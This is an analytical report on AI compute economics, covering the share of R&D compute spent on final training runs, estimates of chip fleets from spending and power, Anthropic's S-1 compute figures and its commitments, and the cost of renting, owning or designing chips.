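Small projects sometimes record both the compute behind their reported results and the rest. *DeepLoop* (2026), a study of a language-model design, lists 3,700 H200-hours for its reported language-modelling experiments and another 7,000 for variants and tests left out of the main paper. The total is 2.9 times the reported part. The reported part covers 16 training runs, the longest of which took about 620 GPU-hours, so the total is about 17 times the longest run.

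Staff are also a large part of the cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra by multiplying the number of people credited on each paper by the share of their time they likely spent on the project, their pay and the project's length. Staff made up 29–49% of each model's development cost with equity included, and 19–33% without it. Hardware accounted for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. If GPT-4's $90 million of hardware was 47–64% of its development cost, the total was between about $140 million and $190 million.

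The staff figures depend heavily on guesses. For three of the models, the researchers assumed that a credited person worked between 5% and 80% of full time on it. They consider Gemini Ultra's staff share of 49% unusually high, because Google credited 941 people and makes its own chips cheaply. They left out the cost of acquiring data, so even their widest total doesn't cover everything on the list above.

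### OpenAI's research compute in 2024

Epoch AI has estimated the same ratio for a whole company. According to press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors, the company's 2024 costs included $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running its models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", which is one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the research cost over two years, so it counted $2 billion as spent in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

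Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced in roughly the year to March 2025. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric mean of each range gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. Epoch AI's estimate for all the final runs together was about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending.

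The two-year assumption has a modest effect on the result. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research compute that year, the share of the final runs rises to 12%. If it spread the cost over three years, the share falls to 8%. A bigger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research". The documents also date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. OpenAI's spending has grown greatly since then, so the split may have changed. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

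### The MiniMax and Z.ai filings

In January 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), listed their shares in Hong Kong. Their listing documents state what they spent on R&D compute, so analysts no longer have to rely on leaks for that figure. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these amounts with estimates for the models the companies had released.

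One analysis matched four quarters of each company's spending with models released one quarter later, since developers pay for compute before a model comes out. It converted each model's operations into dollars by assuming a rental price of $1.50–3.00 an hour and a utilisation of 15–35% for ordinary training, with lower utilisation for reinforcement learning. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute, of which final training runs made up an estimated 22.6%, or about $32 million. Z.ai spent $216 million, of which final training runs made up an estimated 12.3%, or about $27 million.

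The totals come from the filings, but the numerators are outside estimates. About 40% of MiniMax's numerator comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu could only narrow the cost of its final run to between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding all Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its filing counts only fees paid to outside providers and omits R&D on the company's own machines.

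The period is also uncertain. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for just the first three quarters of 2025. If so, spending over four quarters must have been more than $141 million. MiniMax's share would then be between 17% and 22%, assuming the missing quarter cost no more than an average quarter of 2025.

MiniMax has also published a cost for part of a single model, the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists it as about $0.53 million in a table of training costs. The figure covers 512 H800s for three weeks, or 258,048 GPU-hours, and is about 0.4% of the company's spending on R&D compute over four quarters. Before the reinforcement learning, MiniMax continued pre-training an earlier model, with 46 billion active parameters, on another 7.5 trillion tokens. That takes 2.1e24 FLOP by the counting method,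 which would cost $3 million to $8 million at $2 per GPU-hour and Denain and Wu's utilisation. So the published figure leaves out a stage that probably cost 6 to 15 times as much, as well as the earlier model and all the experiments.

The ratios from all these cases look like this:

| Case | Total compute ÷ final-run compute | Where the ratio comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | At least 1.14 | Published smaller models |
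| Meta's AI infrastructure | 1.5 | An estimate for the whole company |
| OPT-175B | About 2 | The developers' rough statement |
| BLOOM | 2.7 | Published smaller models |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 4.4 | Listing documents and estimated runs |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 8.1 | Listing documents and estimated runs |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 10.4 | Press reports and estimated runs |

The ratios for the three companies are higher partly because a company's R&D compute includes basic research, work on future models, and models it never releases. Companies may also run more experiments per final training run than they did in 2022, but these cases aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

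Multiplying V3's $5.576 million by Cottier and colleagues' factor gives $7–22 million for the compute behind the model. The company ratios give $25–58 million. These ranges suggest what to expect if DeepSeek works like other developers, but they are not estimates of what it spent, because it has not published the data needed to make one. For V3 alone to have cost hundreds of millions, DeepSeek's spending would have to follow a much more unusual pattern.

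DeepSeek might need fewer experiments if it can learn from other companies. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what works or train on the leaders' outputs. MiniMax's share fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, because it looks much like OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

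All three shares are of spending. Chips do less arithmetic per hour during experiments, because they sit idle between jobs and while engineers look for faults. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the R&D spending but 17.5% of the operations.

The listing documents also report staff costs. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, or 25% of its combined spending on staff and R&D compute. Z.ai spent $72 million in the first half of the year, or 28%. Both shares are slightly below the 29–49% that Cottier and colleagues found, even though they cover all employees, not only researchers. One reason may be that both companies mostly rent their computing, and rent is usually higher than the amortised cost that Cottier and colleagues used. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* notes that MiniMax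 has no training clusters of its own. MiniMax also pays outside firms to label its data, so its staff costs leave out some of the human work behind its models.

### Questions to ask about a headline training cost

- Which model does the figure belong to, and does it include the base model underneath? For a reasoning model, the base may account for most of the compute.
- Where does the count stop? A developer that says "full training" may still leave out failed runs, experiments and the models that wrote the training data. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models to teach V4, its 2026 model, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. A figure for V4 should make clear whether it includes them.
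- Is it rent, depreciation or a purchase, and at what price?
- Do the hours fit the model? The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.7e24 FLOP. At V3's efficiency, this would need about 7.9 million H800-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. A much lower figure for the whole run would need an explanation, such as faster chips or more arithmetic in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers.
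- Who supplied the number? A developer's own log, a listing document and an analyst's guess at a chip count deserve different amounts of trust, even when they appear in the same article.
- Does the figure next to it cover the same things? If one covers a final run and the other a year of research, the ratio between them says little about which company trains more cheaply. The comparison should use the widest boundary that both figures can meet, or leave out the ratio.

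## Estimating a company's hardware from its spending or power

A company's total computing bill gives a rough estimate of how many chips it has available, although the bill covers far more than any one model. The electrical power of its data centres gives a second estimate. Both estimates include rented and idle chips.

### From spending to chips

H100-equivalents at a date = yearly rate of spending at that date ÷ (price per H100-equivalent-hour × 8,760)

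The part in brackets is the cost of renting one H100-equivalent for a year. At $1.95 an hour, it comes to $17,082.

Press reports and company accounts usually give totals for a whole year. If spending more than doubles every year, the rate in December is far above the year's average. An estimator who has the totals for two consecutive years can fit a curve of steady exponential growth through them and read off the rate at the turn of the year:

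rate at the end of the first year = second year's total × ln r ÷ (r − 1)

Here r is the second year's total divided by the first year's. Epoch AI uses this approach for Anthropic, which reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. The ratio is 2.72, so the formula gives a rate of about $4.0 billion a year at the end of 2024. (The geometric mean of the two totals, $4.1 billion, is nearly the same and needs no logarithm.)

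Spending may not have grown steadily. Epoch AI assumes that growth within 2025 was about 1.16 times as fast as the average between the two years, which implies a lower spending rate at the start of 2025, $3.58 billion a year. Dividing that by $17,082 gives about 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. Dividing the 2024 total of $2.5 billion by the same price would give only 146,000, the average for 2024.

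Nearly all of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the rate of spending, which could be between $2.73 billion and $4.47 billion, and the price, which could be between $1.51 and $2.52. Each is uncertain by a factor of nearly 1.3 either way, and the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 1.43. Even if the price were known exactly, the estimate would still range from about 163,000 to 267,000. The price is uncertain because long contracts and cheaper chips from Amazon and Google lower it, while any costs in the bill other than chip time raise it.

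Anthropic's accounts, published since, can be used to check the spending-based estimate. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). This is 8% more than the press figure. Only $2.33 billion was spent in the first half of the year, so growth in 2025 was even more uneven than Epoch AI assumed. Fitting an exponential curve to the two halves gives an annual rate of about $3.1 billion at the end of 2024, or 182,000 H100-equivalents at the same price. This is 13% below Epoch AI's central estimate and well inside its interval.

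The estimator also has to use expenses rather than cash payments. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* quotes a press report that Anthropic burned through $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, probably because of a one-off payment for access to data centres that made up more than half of the total. That payment would be at least $2.8 billion, so the company's reported cloud bill of $2.5 billion for the year can't include all of it. Adding the payment to that bill would count chips that Anthropic was going to use later.

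The same article, citing a single unnamed source, reports that Anthropic paid Amazon $1.35 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. If so, Amazon received about 54% of Anthropic's 2024 cloud bill, and its average monthly revenue from Anthropic grew by a factor of 2.6, close to the growth in Anthropic's reported total.

### From power to chips

Power avoids the problem of turning a year's total into a rate, because a company usually states its capacity for a particular date. The calculation has four steps:

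1. Find out whether the figure is IT power. If it is the whole site's power, divide it by the site's PUE.
2. Split the capacity by the year in which the company added it.
3. Work out which chips the company probably installed each year.
4. Divide the power that goes to each type of chip by the IT power of one chip, convert the chips to H100-equivalents and add them up.

OpenAI has disclosed capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It added 0.4 gigawatts in 2024 and 1.3 in 2025. The 2025 additions make up over two-thirds of the final total, so an estimate of OpenAI's hardware depends most on the chips on sale that year.

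For the third step, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of types as Nvidia's sales outside China. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips in those years and rented them on long contracts, so older chips stayed in the fleet. The mix has to be expressed as each type's share of total power. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, a company that added 100 megawatts with the same mix would have added 60 megawatts of the first type and 40 megawatts of the second, or 40,000 chips of each.

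For the fourth step, Epoch AI takes the power of a server per GPU and adds 14% for other IT equipment. An H100 then needs 1,453 watts and a GB200 needs 2,090. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet had about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for each newer Blackwell chip, according to the same model. Leaving aside a small number of older A100s and treating all Blackwell chips as GB200s, the conversion is:

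- One Blackwell chip and 1.48 older chips need 2,090 + 1.48 × 1,453, or about 4,240 watts.
- They equal 2.53 + 1.48, or 4.01, H100s.
- Each megawatt therefore runs about 945 H100-equivalents, and 1.9 gigawatts runs about 1.8 million.

That would be roughly 660,000 H100s and H200s and 450,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's full model adds the A100s and small corrections to the power figure and gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

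The estimate would be 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s, so the estimator has to know roughly how many GB200s were running. This depends on the deployment lag, the time between Nvidia recording a sale and the customer switching the chip on. Sales of Blackwell chips such as the GB200 started only around the end of 2024, so with a long lag, more of OpenAI's 2025 additions would be older chips that do less arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI allows for a lag of 1.5 to 6 months, which changes the H100-equivalents per megawatt by up to about 17% either way.

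There is little evidence on the length of the lag. The cloud company CoreWeave used to take about three months after delivery to start earning money from its hardware, and had cut this to weeks by late 2025. But overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months early that year. Applying a typical lag to every chip can also give the wrong count when some chips take much longer than others. Suppose that the total number of chips sold has grown from 1 million to 3 million in a year, and that a third of all chips go into service immediately while the others wait a year. Then 1.67 million chips are in service, but applying a one-year lag to every chip would give only 1 million.

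The largest risk of overestimating is that the 1.9 gigawatts is the power of whole sites. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance, partly because the estimate would then fall to just over 1 million, which it finds surprisingly low. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts matters little, because the error is at most 50 megawatts, less than 3% of the total.

The power figures probably also leave out chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them could raise the total by up to about 25%. Whether to count them depends on the question, because they ran OpenAI's models, but OpenAI didn't pay for them and may not have been able to move them to research.

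### Comparing the two estimates for OpenAI

OpenAI's reported cloud spending was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI has also converted these figures to H100-equivalents, so readers can check the methods against each other.

| Date | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

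The two estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%, and their inputs are largely separate, since one uses watts and the other rental prices. This is good evidence that the fleet was somewhere near 1.7 million, but they are this close partly by luck, because each estimate could easily be off by 30%.

In 2024, the spending estimate is 32% higher than the power estimate, which has a fairly firm upper limit. Almost none of OpenAI's chips at that time were Blackwells. Even if every chip had been an H100 and the servers had been the only IT equipment drawing power, 0.6 gigawatts would have run only 471,000 chips. For the power estimate to reach the spending estimate of 506,000, the disclosed power would also have to be too low.

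The spending estimate has no such limit, but it depends on how spending grew within each year. With steady growth, the formula gives a spending rate of $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024. At that rate, Epoch AI's estimate of 506,000 H100-equivalents implies a price of about $2.30 per H100-equivalent-hour. If most of 2025's growth came late in the year, the rate at the end of 2024 would have been lower. A rate of $7.7 billion a year would lower the spending estimate to match the power estimate at the same price.

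This is plausible, because OpenAI's power more than tripled in 2025 while its annual spending grew only 2.4 times. But a lower starting point requires steeper growth to reach the same $16.3 billion, so the rate at the end of 2025 would be higher. That would raise the spending estimate for that date to about 2 million and worsen its match with the power estimate. Prices or costs other than chip time probably explain part of the gap too.

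The spending method is also harder to apply to the end of 2025, because no later spending total exists to fix the curve. If spending grew steadily from 2024, the rate would be about $24 billion a year. If OpenAI spends the $50 billion it plans to in 2026, the rate would be about $27 billion. Epoch AI prefers the power estimates for both dates, and the 2024 comparison supports this choice.

Nvidia's annual report offers a rough check on the estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Companies often use 10% of revenue as the threshold for mentioning a customer, though Nvidia did not say how much this one contributed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025,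 and 1.74 million is about 13% of that.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement for its share sale, on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware used it to divide the computing bill:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Cost of revenue (serving paying customers) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
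| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last line is the total minus the two lines above it. It is a minimum because the cost of revenue may include expenses other than computing. At least 66% of the bill for the first half of 2026 therefore went to something other than serving customers and free users.

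This is still far from a training cost, because the remainder includes research experiments and the company's own use of Claude. That internal use could be substantial, since Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026).

Final training runs took about 10–23% of research and development compute at the three companies in the last section. The same shares of $5.93 billion would be $0.6–1.3 billion for half a year. Anthropic's accounts don't show whether its share is similar, and if internal use is large, even the lower figure could be too high.

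Converting the remainder to operations gives a rough ceiling on the size of a training run. At $1.95 an hour, $5.93 billion pays for about 3 billion H100-equivalent-hours. If all the chips trained one model in 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, they would do about 4e27 FLOP. Any training run that fitted into those six months was almost certainly much smaller, because the money also had to pay for everything else. Lower prices or 8-bit arithmetic would raise the ceiling.

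The split between serving customers and everything else also depends on how a company allocates shared costs. Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how it divides the cost. If customers need half of a company's chips during the 12 busiest hours of the day and a tenth during the other 12, dividing the bill by chip-hours would assign 30% of it to serving customers. Dividing it by the capacity customers need at the busiest time would assign 50%.

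The serving share reflects how much of a limited supply of compute the company let customers use, so a low share does not show that they wanted little. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute.

Before the filing, outsiders had to work from press reports. Epoch AI divided the reported $6.8 billion bill for 2025 into $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion, or about 40%, for inference. The inference share is consistent with the maximum of 44% that Tom's Hardware calculated for the first half of the year. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from Anthropic's reported gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Because that cost includes only what the company counts as serving customers, this method also counts experiments and internal use as training.

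### The third quarter and the price of short-term computing

The first version of Anthropic's S-1 left the third-quarter figures blank. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that an amendment of 2 November listed compute and infrastructure expenses of $18.81 billion for the nine months to September. Subtracting first-half expenses leaves $9.86 billion for the third quarter. The final prospectus, from the time of the stock-market listing on 19 November, also used accounts to the end of September, so the third quarter remains the latest available.

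Other reports cover most of the earlier quarters. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the third-quarter figure was 382% higher than a year earlier, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. The other quarters can be calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Yearly rate |
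|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | about $2.0 billion | $8 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $3.0 billion | $12 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $3.3 billion | $13 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $22 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $39 billion |

Quarterly figures make the spending method much more reliable. The spending rate at the end of 2025 must have been close to $12.5 billion a year, between the rates for the quarters on either side. Total spending for 2025 was $7.33 billion, so dividing that by a price per chip would have underestimated the number of chips by about 40%.

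The jump in spending in the third quarter of 2026 is harder to convert into a number of chips, because the price changed along with the quantity. Anthropic bought $5 billion of its computing through short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's return to an operating loss mainly to this purchase. Spending rose 76% in one quarter, but the number of chips must have risen by less if the short-term share grew.

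Anthropic has not said how much more it paid. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 GPUs. Epoch AI presumes these are Blackwells, which would make them equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. The price would then be about $4.50 per H100-equivalent-hour, which is one indication of what computing cost in 2026.

If Anthropic had paid $1.95 per hour for each H100-equivalent throughout the third quarter, its spending would have covered an average of 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If half of its spending went to short-term contracts at $4.50 per hour and the rest to long contracts at $1.95, the average falls to about 1.65 million. Anthropic's actual prices in 2026 are not known, so this range shows how much the result depends on the assumed price and should not be used as an estimate of the fleet.

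Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys long-term capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so much of its 2026 bill reflects prices from 2025 or late 2024. Anthropic expects to use more short-term computing soon, so the price needed to convert its spending into hardware will probably keep changing.

### Commitments and spending

Anthropic's commitments turn into expenses in its accounts only when the computing becomes available. Press reports have given very different totals for them. Reuters counted at least $518 billion with six partners in an early, confidential version of the prospectus. After the public filing, MarketWatch counted up to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Tom's Hardware reached a range of $782–807 billion by adding the deals that the filing names. The individual contracts explain the difference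 between $518 billion and the top of that range:

| Partner | In the $518 billion | In the $807 billion | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | 161.2 | No, except on default |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
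| SpaceX and xAI | 84.5 | 120.5 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after the initial periods |
| AMD | 20.0 | 20.0 | Only if AMD breaks the contract, but the amount is not fixed |
| Suppliers of TPUs, 2028–2031 | – | 150.0 | Not stated |
| Nscale | – | 44.6 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | – | 41.3 | Partly |
| Total, in billions of dollars | 518.2 | 807.0 | |

The four firm contracts at the top of the $518 billion column add up to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total, which matches the binding share Reuters reported. Most of the increase to $807 billion comes from the estimated TPU purchases and the Nscale and Lambda contracts, and the rest comes from larger deals with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google. The $807 billion mixes minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates, so it isn't the amount Anthropic must pay.

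A SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026) describes agreements with Anthropic from May 2026 worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in total. Later agreements raised the maximum to $120.5 billion and the monthly bill at full delivery to about $3.1 billion. But once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, Anthropic could leave by paying only for the notice period, or about $9 billion.

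Other totals include different sets of commitments. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the Wall Street Journal counted about $450 billion of cloud agreements. UA.News reports that Fortune counted $542–567 billion, made up of $417 billion of agreements that begin in 2026 or 2027 and $125–150 billion of reserved capacity for 2028 to 2031. UA.News dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Tom's Hardware's figure of about $55 billion for minimum purchases at that date. The $55 billion excludes equipment leases, but adding all of Broadcom's leases would raise it to only $216 billion. The date is probably wrong, or the count includes later contracts.

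In the November amendment, Anthropic gave its own total of about $895.4 billion, including contracts it signed after September. It updated this figure to $900.9 billion in the final prospectus. The company's total is higher than the newspapers' sums because it covers deals that the filing doesn't describe. The named contracts end by 2036, but some of the company's payments are due as late as 2045.

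Dividing such a total by a rental price gives chip-hours, but estimating the fleet size also requires knowing the period. At $1.95 an hour, $895.4 billion would rent about 10 million H100-equivalents for five years or 2.6 million for twenty. The payment schedule is more useful than the total. Anthropic expects to incur $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Between those dates, spending would average about $116 billion a year.

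The $69.8 billion is the part most like ordinary spending. It is nearly 1.8 times the third quarter's annualized rate, and any new short-term computing would add to it. Late deliveries would push some of it into later years, because Anthropic does not record the expense until it can use the chips.

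## Comparing developers that rent, own or design their chips

Two developers can differ much more in spending than in power capacity. In 2025, Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing and OpenAI spent $16.3 billion, so Anthropic spent 42% as much. But OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of the year, which is 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. If both comparisons are right, Anthropic got almost 1.8 times as much capacity per dollar.

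### Possible explanations for the mismatch

Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have grown late in the year, paid less for its chips, used less efficient chips or kept its accounts differently. OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic's published accounts now allow rough calculations for most of these explanations.

Late growth matters because the power figures describe 31 December, while the bills cover the whole year. But it can explain the gap only if Anthropic grew later in the year than OpenAI, which was also growing quickly. Anthropic's bill for 2025 was $7.33 billion, according to its accounts, or 45% of OpenAI's. By the end of the year, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $12.5 billion a year and OpenAI at perhaps $24–27 billion, which puts Anthropic's rate at 46–52% of OpenAI's. Late growth therefore explains only a small part of the gap. OpenAI's quarterly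 bills would show how much, but the company has put off its stock-market listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times, and may not publish accounts before then.

Anthropic's less efficient chips also explain only a little of its gap with OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 used about 52% of Anthropic's power. A megawatt runs about 754 H100-equivalents of Trainium2, compared with 977 for the Nvidia chips and TPUs in the rest of its fleet. On these assumptions, Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 842,000 to 1.72 million). That is 68% of OpenAI's 1.74 million, so chip efficiency accounts for the difference between 74% and 68%. Trainium2's exact share matters little, since raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

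Anthropic still seems to have had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing for about half the money. Dividing each company's spending rate by its H100-equivalents gives a price of about $1.20 per H100-equivalent-hour for Anthropic and $1.57–1.77 for OpenAI. In August 2025, large customers paid about $1.30–1.60 for Nvidia chips on long contracts, according to a SemiAnalysis survey that Epoch AI uses. Anthropic's slightly lower price is believable because it rents many chips from Amazon and Google. However, if Anthropic paid $1.57 for everything except Trainium2, its Trainium2 capacity must have cost about $0.76. If its TPUs were also cheap, the Trainium2 discount could have been smaller. Checking this explanation would require contract prices for each type of chip, but Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't split its Amazon spending by chip.

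Differences in accounting could make the mismatch look larger or smaller than it is. Anthropic records an expense when computing becomes available to it. If OpenAI's memo included sites that had power but were not yet available to Anthropic, it counted capacity before Anthropic recorded the expense. But Anthropic's bill includes the computing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Claude for their own customers, while OpenAI's leaves out similar computing at Microsoft. Excluding this computing from Anthropic's bill as well would make the mismatch larger.

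In the memo, OpenAI presented its lead in computing as a reason to invest, as Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. It therefore had a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity, and correcting for that would also make the mismatch larger. But the memo could have overstated Anthropic's capacity by mistake, for example if the 1.4 gigawatts was the power of whole sites. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. At 1.0 gigawatts, Anthropic would have had 53% of OpenAI's power and paid about $1.65 per H100-equivalent-hour, much the same as OpenAI, which would eliminate the mismatch.

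Evidence from Amazon's data centres makes such a low figure unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and had more than 600 megawatts of IT power. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, has about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 265 megawatts at the same efficiency. At least one industry analyst says this site also serves Anthropic. Together, the two sites come to about 0.9 gigawatts, so a total of 1.0 gigawatts would leave only about 0.1 for Anthropic's TPUs and Nvidia chips.

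Cheaper chips are therefore probably the main explanation, though an overestimate in the memo may also contribute. If Anthropic gave a capacity figure and said whether it meant IT power, that would show how much each contributed.

### Why a dollar buys different amounts

A developer that rents chips covers the cloud company's costs and profit. A developer that owns its chips avoids paying that profit but bears the loss when the chips lose value. A company that designs its own chips also avoids paying most of the profit that Nvidia earns on each GPU.

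Nvidia's profit is a large part of a GPU's price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that one of Google's TPU v4 chips cost about $2,200 to make, while an equivalent GPU cost $12,100 to buy. This 5.5-fold difference doesn't measure Google's saving on computing, because it leaves out the cost of designing the chip and of the server and network that every chip needs. Under the same researchers' rules, the server and network add about $12,300 to the GPU's price. If the TPU needed equipment worth the same amount, it would cost $14,500 installed, 41% less than the GPU's $24,400.

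Newer evidence points to a similar saving. Epoch AI reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that an hour of a TPUv7 costs its owner 44% less than an hour of a GB200. Google also pays no cloud company's margin on its own chips, so Epoch AI thinks an H100-equivalent-hour costs Google less than $1. Anthropic's TPU leases from Broadcom could in principle show what an outside customer pays, but the prospectus omits how much capacity they cover.

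The table shows how many H100-equivalents $1 billion a year would pay for. The ownership figure comes from dividing the earlier estimate of $2.03 per GB200-hour by 2.53. The TPU figure comes from reducing the $2.03 by 44% and dividing the result by 2.3. This combines two analysts' cost models, so it is only approximate.

| How a company gets computing | Cost per H100-equivalent-hour | H100-equivalents for $1 billion a year |
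|---|---|---|
| Renting from SpaceX from October 2026 | $4.50 | 25,000 |
| Renting Nvidia chips on a long contract, August 2025 | $1.30–1.60 | 71,000–88,000 |
| Owning GB200s | $0.80 | 142,000 |
| Designing and owning TPUv7s | $0.49 | 231,000 |

The most expensive option costs about nine times as much as the cheapest. Part of that gap comes from the 2026 shortage rather than from the difference between renting and owning. The costs in the last two rows also apply only if the owner uses every chip all year, and they exclude chip design.

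An owner's accounts can make its computing look even cheaper. xAI spent $6 billion on its Colossus data centre in 2024, and the first 100,000 H100s began running in September. If the equipment lasts six years, depreciation for 2024 is only about $300 million. Renting 100,000 H100s from September to December at $2 an hour each would have cost almost $600 million. A comparison of xAI with a renter could use $300 million, $600 million or $6 billion for the same cluster in the same year. The rental estimate of $600 million is the closest match to a renter's bill.

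### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing, resell its models and compete with it. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon invested $8.0 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more and has arranged a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers computing to Anthropic. From January 2024 to September 2025, Anthropic reportedly paid Amazon about $4.0 billion for cloud services, half of what Amazon had invested.

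These payments are for real chips, so they belong in an estimate of Anthropic's computing, but the price Anthropic pays is hard to infer. A cloud company that owns part of its customer can afford to charge it less, because it gains if the customer becomes more valuable. Suppose it charges $1.20 for computing it could rent to somebody else for $1.60. The $0.40 discount is in effect another investment, but it does not appear in the customer's computing bill, so dividing that bill by $1.60 would underestimate the fleet by a quarter. There is no public evidence that Amazon or Google gave Anthropic such a discount, but their stakes in the company make a market price a less reliable assumption.

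Suppliers can also lower a developer's costs by taking on its financial risk. Cape Fear Advisors describes a financing company that bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The guarantee should reduce the interest that lenders charge, which would allow a lower rent. Another developer of the same size without such a backer would probably pay more for the same chips.

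The date of a contract can matter more than the supplier. A developer that signed a long contract in August 2025 could get about three times as much computing per dollar as Google gets under its 2026 deal with SpaceX. Google rents at this price even though it probably owns more AI chips than any other company. Two developers with equal bills in late 2026 could therefore have very different amounts of computing.

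### Models that run on other companies' clouds

Businesses can use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and OpenAI's models through Microsoft, but the two developers account for these sales differently. Anthropic records everything customers pay as its own revenue, pays for the computing and gives the cloud company a share. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue and did not pay for the computing.

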